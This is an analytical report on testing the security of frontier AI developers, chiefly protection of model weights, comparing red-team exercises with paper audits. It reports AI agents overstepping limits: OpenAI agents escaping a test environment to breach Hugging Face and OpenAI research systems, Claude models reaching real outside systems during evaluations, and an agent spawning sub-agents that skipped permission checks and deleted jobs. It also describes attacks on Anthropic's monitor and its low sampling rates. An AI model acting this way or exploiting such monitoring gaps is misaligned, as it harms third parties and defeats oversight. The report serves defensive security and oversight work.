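Someone who didn't run the defence should decide whether each finding is closed. Even an honest head of security may be reluctant to tell the board that a costly repair failed. The Bank of England wants risk managers and internal auditors to oversee repairs. These staff may not know enough to judge a fix to a training cluster, so a developer can have the testers retest it and an auditor check the evidence. This adds time and expense, so the developer may want to reserve the full procedure for urgent and high-priority findings.

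### How incentives distort the results

Testers who want another contract have a reason to be gentle, and the developer's own staff may try to improve the score instead of the defences. If executives reward a short time to detection, the monitoring team can report every odd event as an attack. This lowers the average time, but a real attack gets lost among the false alarms. If executives count open findings, someone may downgrade an urgent fault to minor. Gekker and colleagues warn that organisations may optimise for metrics without materially improving their defences.

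| Problem | Possible remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testers go easy on a regular client | Change firms between exercises | The new firm has to learn the systems, and more outsiders know the weaknesses |
| The developer chooses and pays its testers | Let an authority choose them, or pay them from an industry fund | The developer has less say over who sees its secrets |
| Testers exaggerate faults to sell repairs | Bar the testing firm from the repair work | The people who understand the fault best can't fix it |
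| Payment per finding produces trivial findings | Pay only for serious ones that an outsider confirms | Arguments about what counts as serious |
| Staff prepare for last year's attacks | Require different methods each time | Scores are harder to compare from year to year |
| Findings stay open | Show the board the age and owner of each one | Less time for the board's other business |

The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments, and says regulators will ask questions when they don't. This may be harder for AI developers than for banks, because few teams understand both intrusion and large AI systems. A developer could keep one or two testers who know its systems and replace the rest, though the testing would then be less independent.

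The way red-team firms are paid is harder to change. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors of AI companies less dependent on the companies they audit. If an industry fund paid the firms, a firm's findings would have less effect on whether it won its next contract, but the developers that pay into the fund might still press for lenient firms. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. This body could have a second firm repeat a sample of red-team exercises, but each repeat would cost almost as much as the original.

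All these remedies depend on the scores measuring something real. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether different assessors reach the same conclusions, and whether organisations that score well suffer fewer incidents. Until such studies exist, a developer can use its score to find what needs repair but shouldn't treat it as a forecast of incidents.

### Continuous or periodic testing

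An exercise tests the defences only as they are at the time. Significant banks in the EU must be tested at least every three years. If faults appear at random times, a test every three years leaves the average fault undetected for 18 months, even if each test finds every fault. An annual test reduces this to six months. A weekly automated attack would reduce it to three or four days, but only for faults that the attack can detect. Attackers' capabilities can also change greatly in three years. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would double more than seven times in that period.

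Gekker and colleagues think continuous or nearly continuous attacks may be more valuable than periodic ones. They cite the US nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. An AI developer that copied this would find new faults sooner and could test repairs the same week.

But a permanent red team has drawbacks. Defenders who see its attacks every day may dismiss a real intruder as another test. The testers become colleagues of the people they test, and some testers always have hidden access that a thief could steal. Automated attacks also tend to check one defence at a time, so they may not show whether a patient team could combine several small faults into a route to the weights.

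A developer can combine the two by repeating known attacks automatically every week and commissioning a full, secret exercise once a year. It should also test after a large change, such as moving to a new data centre. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for audits, with conclusions that lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold. Red-team findings could lapse in the same way. For instance, results on the weight store could expire when the developer moves the store.

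### What to tell the board, a regulator and the public

The testers' full report is close to a set of instructions for stealing from the developer. The ECB calls for a register of all copies and restricted access to them. A bank that is tested must share the report with the official who oversees the test, or at least let that official read it in full on the bank's premises. An AI developer could likewise let a regulator read the full report on site, so that the document never has to leave the building.

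Most readers need less detail. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) describes a summary for senior managers and authorities that covers the scope, footholds, flags, main findings and their causes, but leaves out technical details of the weaknesses. The summary also describes the defences the testers couldn't get past, which helps a board avoid cutting ones that work.

| Reader | What to include | What to leave out |
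|---|---|---|
| Board | Which assets the testers reached and with what help; times to detection and containment; the skill an attacker would need; overdue repairs; decisions that need money | Names of machines, passwords, tools and step-by-step routes |
| Regulator | All of the above; the reasons for each exclusion; any purple-teaming during the attack; causes, repair dates and retest results | Technical details, unless an official reads them on site |
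| Public | The attacker imitated; the size of the team and weeks of attack; who ran the test; footholds; whether the testers reached each objective; the share of urgent faults that have passed a retest | Open faults, routes, suppliers' names and exact reaction times |

The public version should leave out exact reaction times, because a thief who reads that the staff need three days to notice a transfer knows how long there is to finish copying. The developer can instead tell the public whether its staff stopped the testers before they reached the objective, which is more useful to outsiders.

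The developer should also wait to publish until it has repaired the urgent faults, with a fixed latest date so that slow repairs can't delay the statement indefinitely. The statement can describe the test without telling a thief where to start. If Calder Reach's testers copied the marker file in week 11, for example, the developer could later say that eight outside testers imitated a state-sponsored group for 16 weeks, and that they copied a stand-in for its newest model after receiving a researcher's account and a connection inside the cluster. It could add that a second firm had since failed to repeat the theft in nine attempts.

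The Bank of England can safely publish more about specific weaknesses than a single firm could, because it combines results from many firms and names none of them. A regulator could do the same for AI developers, but so few are at the frontier that readers might guess which one had a given weakness. Combining several years of results and waiting until every firm has made its repairs would reduce that risk, but other developers would learn the lessons later.

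## What AI developers have tested and disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that outside specialists attack their systems with permission, but their accounts omit what the attackers reached and how quickly anyone noticed them. Unplanned incidents have revealed more about how the two companies' defences perform, as have a few tests of the software that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic.

### OpenAI's simulated attacks

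In March 2025, OpenAI announced a partnership with SpecterOps, a security company that specialises in imitating attackers. According to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), SpecterOps continuously runs simulated attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure, including its corporate, cloud and production environments. OpenAI uses these attacks to find weaknesses and improve detection and response, so they seem closer to red-teaming than to a penetration test of one product. Testing production systems is a good sign because they may contain forgotten accounts and hurried changes that a clean copy lacks.

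The announcement gives no results and doesn't state the size of the team, the class of attacker or whether the monitoring staff know about the attacks. "Continuous" could describe a team working full-time all year or an automated tool that a consultant checks every month. OpenAI also mentions a real phishing campaign against its employees and says it shares what it learns about such attacks with other AI developers. Testers at those companies could then imitate a known attacker instead of inventing one.

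SpecterOps' own statements confirm that it has worked with OpenAI and show that the two companies have become close. In April 2026, SpecterOps (2026) announced its place in an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with advanced cyber skills, and named OpenAI as one of the organisations where it had gained its experience. In June, it joined a second programme, through which it brings OpenAI's technology to its own customers, and in August it explained why it had signed OpenAI's call for collective cyber defence. The two companies also produce training material together to improve the security skills of OpenAI's models. SpecterOps could therefore lose more than a testing contract if it embarrassed OpenAI, though none of this shows that it is lenient with the company.

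SpecterOps suggests that boards measure progress by the number of dangerous paths to important assets that their company has eliminated. This count could mislead a board, because SpecterOps also estimates that a large organisation may have billions of attack paths. Deleting one overpowered account might remove a million of them, but a thief would need only one remaining path. The board should also ask whether testers can still reach the asset.

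### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. For OpenAI's defenders, this resembled an assumed-breach test, in which the attackers start inside the company, except that it had no rules of engagement and nobody had planned it or could have called it off in advance.

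The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. In an exercise, this would count as about nine days to detection, though some OpenAI staff may have noticed odd behaviour sooner. In nine days, a thief sending data at only 10 megabits a second could copy out nearly a terabyte. However, the store that holds the model weights may have its own alarms and transfer limits, so the breach doesn't show that a thief could have copied them this way.

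It also raises a question about the simulated attacks that OpenAI had announced 16 months earlier. SpecterOps may never have tested the research environment, which is not among the three that OpenAI named. It may have found the weaknesses, but nobody fixed them in time. Or the agents may have done something that human testers couldn't. OpenAI would need to test more of its systems in the first case, fix weaknesses faster in the second and use different testers in the third. Only someone who has read the reports on the exercises could tell which explanation is right.

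Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has since begun to strengthen its safety requirements and is using AI to improve its defences. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that one of the company's products found 13 security issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes. A personal website is much easier to check than a research cluster.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a larger effort. The company declared an internal "code red" and assigned more than 250 people to examine over 100 service areas, with priority over everything except critical business operations. OpenAI attributes this sprint to what its newer models could find in its systems, so it may not have been a response to the breach. The sprint grew into a continuing programme of finding and repairing faults, and OpenAI is working towards having each repair independently retested after it goes live. The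 numbers of people and service areas show the scale of the effort, but not whether it improved security.

### Anthropic's tests of its weight protections

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a stricter set of safeguards for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They are partly meant to stop most attackers from stealing the models' weights. In its report on these protections, Anthropic says it used red-team exercises to simulate attacks and find gaps in its controls. It also says it regularly has outside penetration testers and red-teamers probe its infrastructure and products for ways around the protections on the weights.

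The report does not name these testers or publish their findings. Anthropic says that outside audits of its first design led to important improvements, but it does not say what was wrong with the design. It also said that it still had exceptions and bypasses to remove from its controls, and that it wanted to bring in penetration testers more often. The companies that host Anthropic's models must also arrange penetration tests.

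Even a good result from these tests would apply only to some attackers. Anthropic's announcement of its ASL-3 protections describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 does not cover a state that specifically targets Anthropic, or an employee with lasting access to the systems that process model weights.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its model weights, such as a limit on outgoing data and approval by a second employee, but none of them is a test. Elsewhere, the report describes a small automated test in which a program checks that new code hasn't allowed data to pass between machines that should be kept separate. Such checks need few resources and can run constantly, but they only confirm rules that have been written down, while a red team looks for routes of attack that nobody anticipated.

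*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the report on ai.rud.is, notes that the August 2026 edition lists the same ten controls, but that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which. An outsider can't tell, for example, whether the limit on outgoing data has an exception large enough for a model to pass through. Anthropic has good reason to hide such details from thieves, but it could publish the outcome of a red-team exercise.

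### Tests and failures of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic has published more about a narrower defence, its use of AI models to monitor AI agents on its internal systems so that staff can catch any that misbehave. The same monitoring might reveal an intruder working through an agent.

The February report gives results from an early test of one such monitor:

| Staged misbehaviour | Cases | Share the monitor flagged |
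|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks with AI-generated tool results | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by AISI | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by researchers linked to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | 46 | 98% |
| Real records that staff edited to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

These rates are limited evidence that Anthropic would detect a real attack. In ordinary use, the monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model then discarded common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic tested only the monitor's initial flagging, so an attack that it flagged might still never have come to a person's attention. The staff who edited the five real records also did not keep adjusting them until the monitor missed something, as a determined attacker would.

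In a tougher test, a staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. As described by ai.rud.is, this is the most informative of Anthropic's disclosed tests, because it has a named outside organisation, a stated length and target, and at least a general result. But it covered only one part of the company's security, the oversight of AI agents, and an unknown number of the vulnerabilities remain unpatched.

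By August, Anthropic's monitor was checking all of some kinds of internal traffic but only a small fraction of others. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If an attack leaves 100 separate records and the monitor samples each one independently at that rate, the chance that it examines at least one is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, and it would still have to recognise the attack.

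In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on sensitive clusters. A future red-team exercise could start from an unmonitored account.

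Anthropic's defences have also faced unplanned tests from its suppliers. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took weights or customer data. By then, however, the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it had given access to Mythos Preview.

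After OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic reported that a review of its own cybersecurity evaluations had found three cases in which a Claude model gained access to another organisation's real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A wider search found four models that had reached the open internet, all during evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The article also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. It also planned an independent review with METR, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not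 fully answered several questions from Congress, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach, which an assumed-breach exercise would be a good way to test.

### Bug bounties and model red-teaming

Companies often describe three kinds of work together: attacks on the company, attacks on its models, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report. In 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. By then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, it had rewarded 209 submissions since April 2023, or about two a week. The number of rewarded submissions could rise because OpenAI's systems got worse or because more people were looking, so it is a poor measure of security.

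A bounty can uncover a dangerous flaw cheaply. But a bounty hunter usually stops after reporting a flaw, while a red team would use it to go further and see whether anyone reacted. In March 2026, OpenAI added a separate bounty for safety problems in its products, including ways to misuse its models that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Rewards under that programme are even weaker evidence about the security of the company's networks.

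"Red-teaming" can mean testing an AI model or testing a developer's own defences, which adds to the confusion. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI planned to hire red-teaming organisations to help curb misuse of its models. Irregular's work with OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra likewise tested the model. A security company may therefore name an AI developer as a client without ever having tried to break into it.

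Anthropic completed a public goal called "world-class internal red-teaming" in October 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that this meant finding jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safeguards. The work did not test the protections on the model weights. Anthropic's automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with its bounty programme, and it took one or two days where the bounties took weeks or months.

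### Offices and data centres

OpenAI's 2025 announcement promises physical safeguards for its new data centres, such as access controls and security monitoring, but mentions no simulated break-in. Anthropic's ASL-3 report covers physical threats, including intruders who steal devices from an office or plant surveillance equipment, and employees coerced into helping. It also describes office security and how guests are managed. The red-team exercises it describes may have included physical testing, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

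Anthropic said in an earlier safety policy that it would begin sweeping its offices for hidden devices, according to NBC Miami. The recorder allegedly planted at OpenAI shows why such sweeps are worthwhile, though they need testing like other defences.

Data centres seem to have received attention later than networks. Anthropic had planned a small mock research environment with extreme security, including physical controls. By October 2026, it had built prototypes, but it had spent most of its effort measuring how much isolated systems would slow its work and had not focused on the physical controls. That month, its updated Frontier Safety Roadmap added data-centre physical security to a broad set of improvements due by July 2027, because Anthropic is building more of its own data centres. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements, so it could meet the goal with some of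 the data-centre work unfinished. The public roadmap doesn't commit Anthropic to testing its data-centre security with a break-in.

### Other developers' safety policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. In these policies, each company explains how it intends to keep the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. Outsiders can use the policies to decide what to ask, but a promise to protect model weights does not show that anyone has tested the protection. Similarly, Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety recommends defences but does not show how well the company's own would work.

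METR's comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since adopted a third version and dropped its specific lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. This may let its engineers choose better defences, but it leaves outsiders with fewer fixed commitments to check. Anthropic also publishes a compliance framework, required by a California law, that describes how it protects its model weights and responds to safety incidents.

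An investor or regulator could ask Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any other developer the same questions: who carried out the test attack, which systems they targeted, what they reached, and whether anyone repeated the attack after the repairs.

### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Under Anthropic's roadmap, these evaluators will get deeper access to models and internal information than outsiders usually have, but the roadmap doesn't mention company security or permission to attack anything.

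"Internal information" could include reports of past exercises, which would let an evaluator check whether the testers had enough time, whether managers removed important systems from the scope, and whether the repairs passed a retest. An evaluator with the power to approve the scope could do much of what the official test manager does for a European bank. Without that power, the evaluator could only describe a weak exercise after it had happened.

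Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including who pays them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. The proposal would be a natural place to settle whether they may see security tests, though letting them do so would give spies more people to target.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request an external review of the Risk Report. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August edition.

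### OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures compared

The table leaves out bug bounties and model red-teaming. It includes two incidents as unplanned tests.

| Test reported | Independent tester named | Physical part included | Result published | Repair confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: continuous simulated attacks | SpecterOps, which has other ties to OpenAI | None mentioned | No | No |
| OpenAI: the Hugging Face breach (unplanned) | None; the attackers were OpenAI's own agents | No | Yes, in an incident report | OpenAI says it is strengthening its requirements |
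| Anthropic: red-team exercises and penetration tests under ASL-3 | No | Physical attack listed as a threat, but no physical test described | No | No |
| Anthropic: early test of its AI monitor | AISI and researchers linked to Apollo Research supplied some of the attacks | No | Yes, 91% to 100% flagged | Not applicable |
| Anthropic: three-week attack on its internal monitoring | METR | No | In general terms | Some faults patched |
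| Anthropic: contractors' misuse of a key (unplanned) | None | No | Yes, including the time to containment | Anthropic says it closed the route the same day |

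## What exercises find that paper audits miss, and the reverse

A test attack on an organisation costs more and carries more risk than a review of its documents, so it is worth doing only if it exposes serious weaknesses that the review would have missed. Published reports of such tests on infrastructure operators, a government agency and airports suggest that they do expose such weaknesses, mostly because documents rarely show how people will react to an intruder. But audits of airport security have also found weaknesses that nobody could have discovered by trying to get past a checkpoint.

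### What a fair comparison would need

A successful attack doesn't prove that auditors would have missed the fault, because they may not have been asked to look for it. A fair comparison would send auditors and testers to the same organisation in the same period, with the same scope and similar budgets. Neither team would see the other's findings, and the organisation would repair nothing until both had finished. Someone who didn't know which team had found each fault would then judge how serious it was. The study would need several organisations, because one brilliant tester or careless auditor could determine the result at any one of them. A regulator that already uses both methods, as the US nuclear regulator does, could probably run such a study.

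None of the evidence below compares exercises and audits of the same systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes detailed accounts of its red-team exercises, but no independent audits of the same networks. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security has used both methods on airport security, but to examine different parts of it.

### Three attacks on real networks

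CISA's red team has attacked companies and federal agencies and published some of the results without naming the targets. CISA (2023) describes a test of a large infrastructure organisation with several sites, and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test of another. In a third test, CISA attacked a federal agency without warning it.

| | First infrastructure organisation (2022) | Second infrastructure organisation | Federal agency (2023) |
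|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 months | About 3 months | About 8 months, the last 3 spent working with the defenders |
| Way in | Deceptive emails | A backdoor left over from earlier security testing | An unpatched web server and, separately, a deceptive email |
| What the testers reached | The server that controls logins, and machines next to two sensitive systems | The login server and several sensitive systems, but not the industrial equipment | The login server, the most sensitive servers and a partner organisation's network |
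| What the defenders did | No sign of detection while the testers were hiding | Found much of the activity on Linux machines but little on Windows | Had reported nothing to CISA after 5 months |

The first organisation would probably have done well in a paper audit. CISA credits it with a "mature cyber posture" and regular penetration tests. The testers checked more than three million internet addresses and found no easy way in. They also tried to crack the passwords of 610 service accounts (accounts that programs use) and failed on all of them. But two of the first seven employees they emailed let them in, and after a second round of emails they took over the login server.

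The testers then stopped hiding and carried out 13 acts meant to provoke a response, such as creating new administrators and sending out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data. Ten of the 13 produced no reported reaction. For the other three, CISA's table records that defenders isolated a machine, antivirus software removed a file, and four users reported fake ransomware, although CISA's summary says the organisation never detected the team. The failure to respond to the outgoing data would worry an AI developer most.

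The same organisation required staff to change their passwords every 60 days, a rule an auditor could quickly confirm. The testers recorded one employee's keystrokes during a change and found that only the last character of the password was different, so the policy was being followed but achieved almost nothing for that employee.

At the second organisation, the security team had already warned managers about the main fault, outdated software on a web server, and the managers had accepted the risk. A participant in a scheme for reporting flaws then broke in through that software. The break-in helped the security team win support for a protective filter, but the team set it to watch for attacks without blocking them. An auditor might have been satisfied with a known risk, a management decision and a new safeguard, but CISA's testers found the server still open, with a backdoor that the earlier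 participant had probably left behind.

These defenders did better than the first group. Once CISA had told them about the server, they cut the testers back to four machines, and the few insiders who knew about the test eventually told them to stand down so that the test could continue. When the testers tried to send out a gigabyte of mock data, a filter on outgoing traffic probably blocked it, but the data got through when they sent it in 100-megabyte pieces. A document stating that the organisation blocked large transfers would have been accurate, but it would have badly misled an AI developer that relied on it to protect model weights.

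The federal agency's security centre learned of the attack only when CISA told it. Some system administrators had spent weeks looking into odd behaviour without the security centre knowing. Nobody at the agency was watching its domain-name traffic (requests to look up internet addresses), which intruders can use to control machines they have taken over, because staff believed their parent organisation was doing so. The agency's own report on part of the break-in covered only the vulnerable servers and left out how far the testers had spread, so an auditor who relied on it would also have missed this.

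The testers moved from the agency's network through one partner organisation into a second. CISA says that ordinary assessments and audits rarely identify or test such routes, because of legal agreements and because different organisations own the networks. An AI developer has similar connections to its cloud provider and contractors. Its testers would need each company's consent to follow them, so a private exercise could easily miss these routes too.

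### What a stricter audit could have caught

CISA could have found many of these faults without attacking anyone. The first organisation hadn't changed the password of one critical account for more than ten years, and the federal agency hadn't changed the passwords of two powerful accounts for more than eight. A list of accounts sorted by password age would have revealed both. An auditor who checked the settings of the second organisation's filter, instead of asking whether it had one, would have seen that the filter blocked nothing.

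The advantage of exercises therefore looks greatest when the audit is weak. An audit that examines settings and logs as well as policies could find much of what CISA's testers exploited, probably for less money. It would be harder to predict from an audit whether staff would notice an unexpected intruder. The second organisation's software stopped the testers' first deceptive email and raised an alert, but no one read the alert. An auditor could find an unread alert only if an attack had already triggered one.

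These three organisations may not be typical. Two of them asked for the test, and CISA chose which results to publish. However, CISA says that in most of its exercises its testers gain access to Active Directory, the system that manages logins on many Windows networks, and rarely meet defenders who can quickly secure and monitor it.

### Covert tests at airports

In 2015, undercover testers from the Homeland Security inspector general's office tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons past screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). They succeeded in 67 of 70 tests, according to ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*, which cites officials briefed on the results. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*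 (2015) reports that government officials confirmed the figures to CNN.

The failure rate comes from a leak before the inspector general had finished the report, and the validated results are classified. CNN's account mentions dozens of airports, but John Roth, the inspector general at the time, gives the number as eight. Roth (2015) told Congress in *TSA* that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent at every airport. The testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, which makes the result more alarming because a trained attacker would presumably have done at least as well.

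Roth also described an earlier covert test that shows why records of spending and equipment are poor evidence of security. In 2014, his office found that the screening of checked baggage was no better than in 2009, although TSA had invested more than $550 million over that period. A paper audit could have confirmed where the money went, but testing whether the screeners and their machines could find a bomb required putting a fake one in a suitcase.

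A test can also reveal that a rule is unsafe even when everyone follows it. In 2025, TSA began letting passengers keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that covert tests then led investigators to question whether the new policy had created a weakness. They found that the scanners couldn't effectively screen shoes, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes on policy* (2026). An audit that only checked whether screeners followed the new policy would have missed this problem.

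Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. CBS News reports that TSA still hadn't responded to the findings about shoes after five months. TSA's own covert tests had already produced results similar to the 2015 failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. After the inspector general's tests, the Secretary of Homeland Security summoned TSA's leaders within 24 hours and ordered a plan to correct the faults. The outside tests seem to have mainly put pressure on the agency to fix weaknesses it already knew about.

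### What the records showed

Roth's auditors carried fake bombs through airport checkpoints, but they also checked more than 900,000 airport workers with access to secure areas against a US intelligence database. They found 73 with active passes and codes linking them to terrorism. Roth (2016) explained that TSA had missed them because government policy didn't allow it to receive all the codes. A code doesn't prove that someone is dangerous, and Roth judged the vetting for terrorism generally effective. Still, testers could have attacked those airports for years without learning that TSA was checking names against an incomplete list.

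The audit also found that about 87,000 records lacked a Social Security number, which TSA cannot legally demand, and that 75,000 records for immigrants lacked a passport number, according to CBS News' *Holes exposed in TSA terror watchlist*. Testing hiring checks with one invented applicant might reveal a weak check, but it wouldn't show how many existing workers had passed through it.

Auditors were still finding faults of this kind in 2026. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports that TSA had failed to enforce its screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them. These badges would have looked like any others to a tester at the door.

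Another 2026 audit examined access to TSA's computer systems. The auditors sampled 362 of the 6,179 people who left the agency in one financial year and found that TSA didn't consistently close their accounts within three days, according to ExecutiveGov's *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit* (2026). Some accounts had unauthorised permissions. The auditors traced these problems to staff reviewing thousands of accounts across 79 systems by spreadsheet, and to a lack of dedicated people for full reviews since a contractor's team finished in 2019. A red team might have exploited one of these accounts without uncovering the staffing problem.

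Wilkinson (2026) reports in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* that auditors warned weak access controls made "catastrophic damage" more likely. The auditors were judging what an attacker could do. At the federal agency that CISA attacked, testers cracked the weak password of a powerful, long-idle account and used it to move through much of one part of the network. A manager who doubts that forgotten accounts matter would find that harder to dismiss than the auditors' warning, but the TSA audit gives a better idea of how common the problem is.

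### Luck, skill and comparing results

An exercise follows only a few routes, and luck partly determines which ones work. At CISA's first organisation, the testers got in by email because two of seven people responded. If each person had a 20% chance of responding, all seven would ignore the emails about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The organisation might then have concluded that its staff were careful. CISA's team also ran out of time to try its plan for reaching one of the sensitive systems, so a fourth month might have changed the main result.

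Testers' habits also affect the results. The federal agency's defenders had learned to catch their own red team, which relied on particular methods, and they missed nearly everything CISA did differently.

Results of covert tests at US airports are hard to compare from year to year. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general again found weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures, but the unclassified summary gives no failure rate (DHS OIG, 2017). An unnamed source put it at about 80%, according to International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. The fall from the earlier figure of 96% may not show progress, because both numbers were leaked and the second set of tests may have used easier or harder items. TSA had also identified deficiencies in its own covert-testing process in 2015, according to the US Congress's watchdog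 (GAO, 2019).

An audit is easier to repeat than an exercise. A second auditor can draw another sample of former employees, apply the same three-day limit and see whether the share of late closures has fallen. The 2026 review was the inspector general's fifth of access controls within the department, so officials can compare one agency with another. However, an agency that knows the questions can prepare for them, and a lower share of late closures doesn't show whether the agency has become harder to break into.

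### Whether AI audits should include attacks

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues call for audits of AI companies that go far beyond reviewing policies. Outside auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims, and would examine the whole organisation, including how it protects its models from theft. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from lower levels where auditors rely more on what the company tells them to the highest, where they can rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two not yet feasible.

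Suppose a developer claims that a criminal gang couldn't copy its model weights. Documents can show that the developer has installed the defences it lists, but the claim is about whether those defences would stop a gang. Testers can check this more directly by attempting the theft, which includes trying doors that the developer says are locked. A security audit of a claim like this should therefore include a simulated attack.

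Red teams have to accept the developer's scope unless the auditor can change it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of merely confirming the company's chosen approach. If the same applied to exercises, the auditor could add a neglected system to the scope.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a whole organisation by examining one part in isolation. If testers fail to reach the weights by three routes, the developer may make this mistake by concluding that the other routes are safe. An auditor can reduce the risk by listing the systems the testers never reached and checking those systems' settings and records.

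Outside tests shouldn't replace a developer's own. TSA's internal tests found much the same failures as the inspector general's, so an organisation can test itself honestly. But TSA's leaders responded faster to an outsider, and the federal agency's experience suggests that defenders can become too familiar with an internal team. It would be sensible for the internal team to do most of the testing and for outsiders to repeat some of its attacks, then try routes it hadn't considered.

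The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance, above specifications for red-teaming. An auditing protocol could itself require a red-team attack, so the ranking doesn't show that the experts preferred paper audits.

### Six faults at an invented developer

Suppose Calder Reach, the imaginary developer, has six faults it doesn't know about. It commissions a paper audit and an exercise in the same three months, and neither team sees the other's work.

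| Fault | Would the paper audit find it? | Would the exercise find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three people with access to the weight store never finished their background checks | Yes, if the auditors check every file | No |
| Forty former contractors still have working accounts | Yes, all forty | Perhaps one or two of them |
| The night analyst on the rota is also covering another job and doesn't read alerts | Probably not, because the rota looks complete | Yes, if the testers attack at night |
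| The limit on outgoing data applies to each connection separately, so a thief can open several | Probably not, because the limit matches the policy | Yes, if the testers get that far |
| Calder Reach and its data-centre company each believe the other monitors a maintenance link | Yes, if the auditors ask both companies | Only if the testers discover the link |
| A researcher has copied a model checkpoint to a forgotten test machine | Probably not, because no record mentions the copy | Only if the testers come across the machine |

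The audit probably finds three faults, the exercise finds two and part of another, and both may miss the checkpoint. A program that searches every disk for files resembling model weights could find it more cheaply than either team. Since the faults are invented, these totals don't show which method is better in general.

What the audit finds also depends on how many staff files the auditors check. If they check a random sample of 60 of the 600 files, they have about a 73% chance of missing all three people with unfinished background checks. They could avoid this by checking the files of everyone who can open the weight store, a much smaller group.

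The forty accounts show why Calder Reach might want both methods. If managers had only the audit, they would know how many accounts there were but could treat them as untidy paperwork and leave them until the next quarter. The exercise would show them that the accounts are dangerous, but without the audit they might close only the one the testers used and leave the other 39 open.

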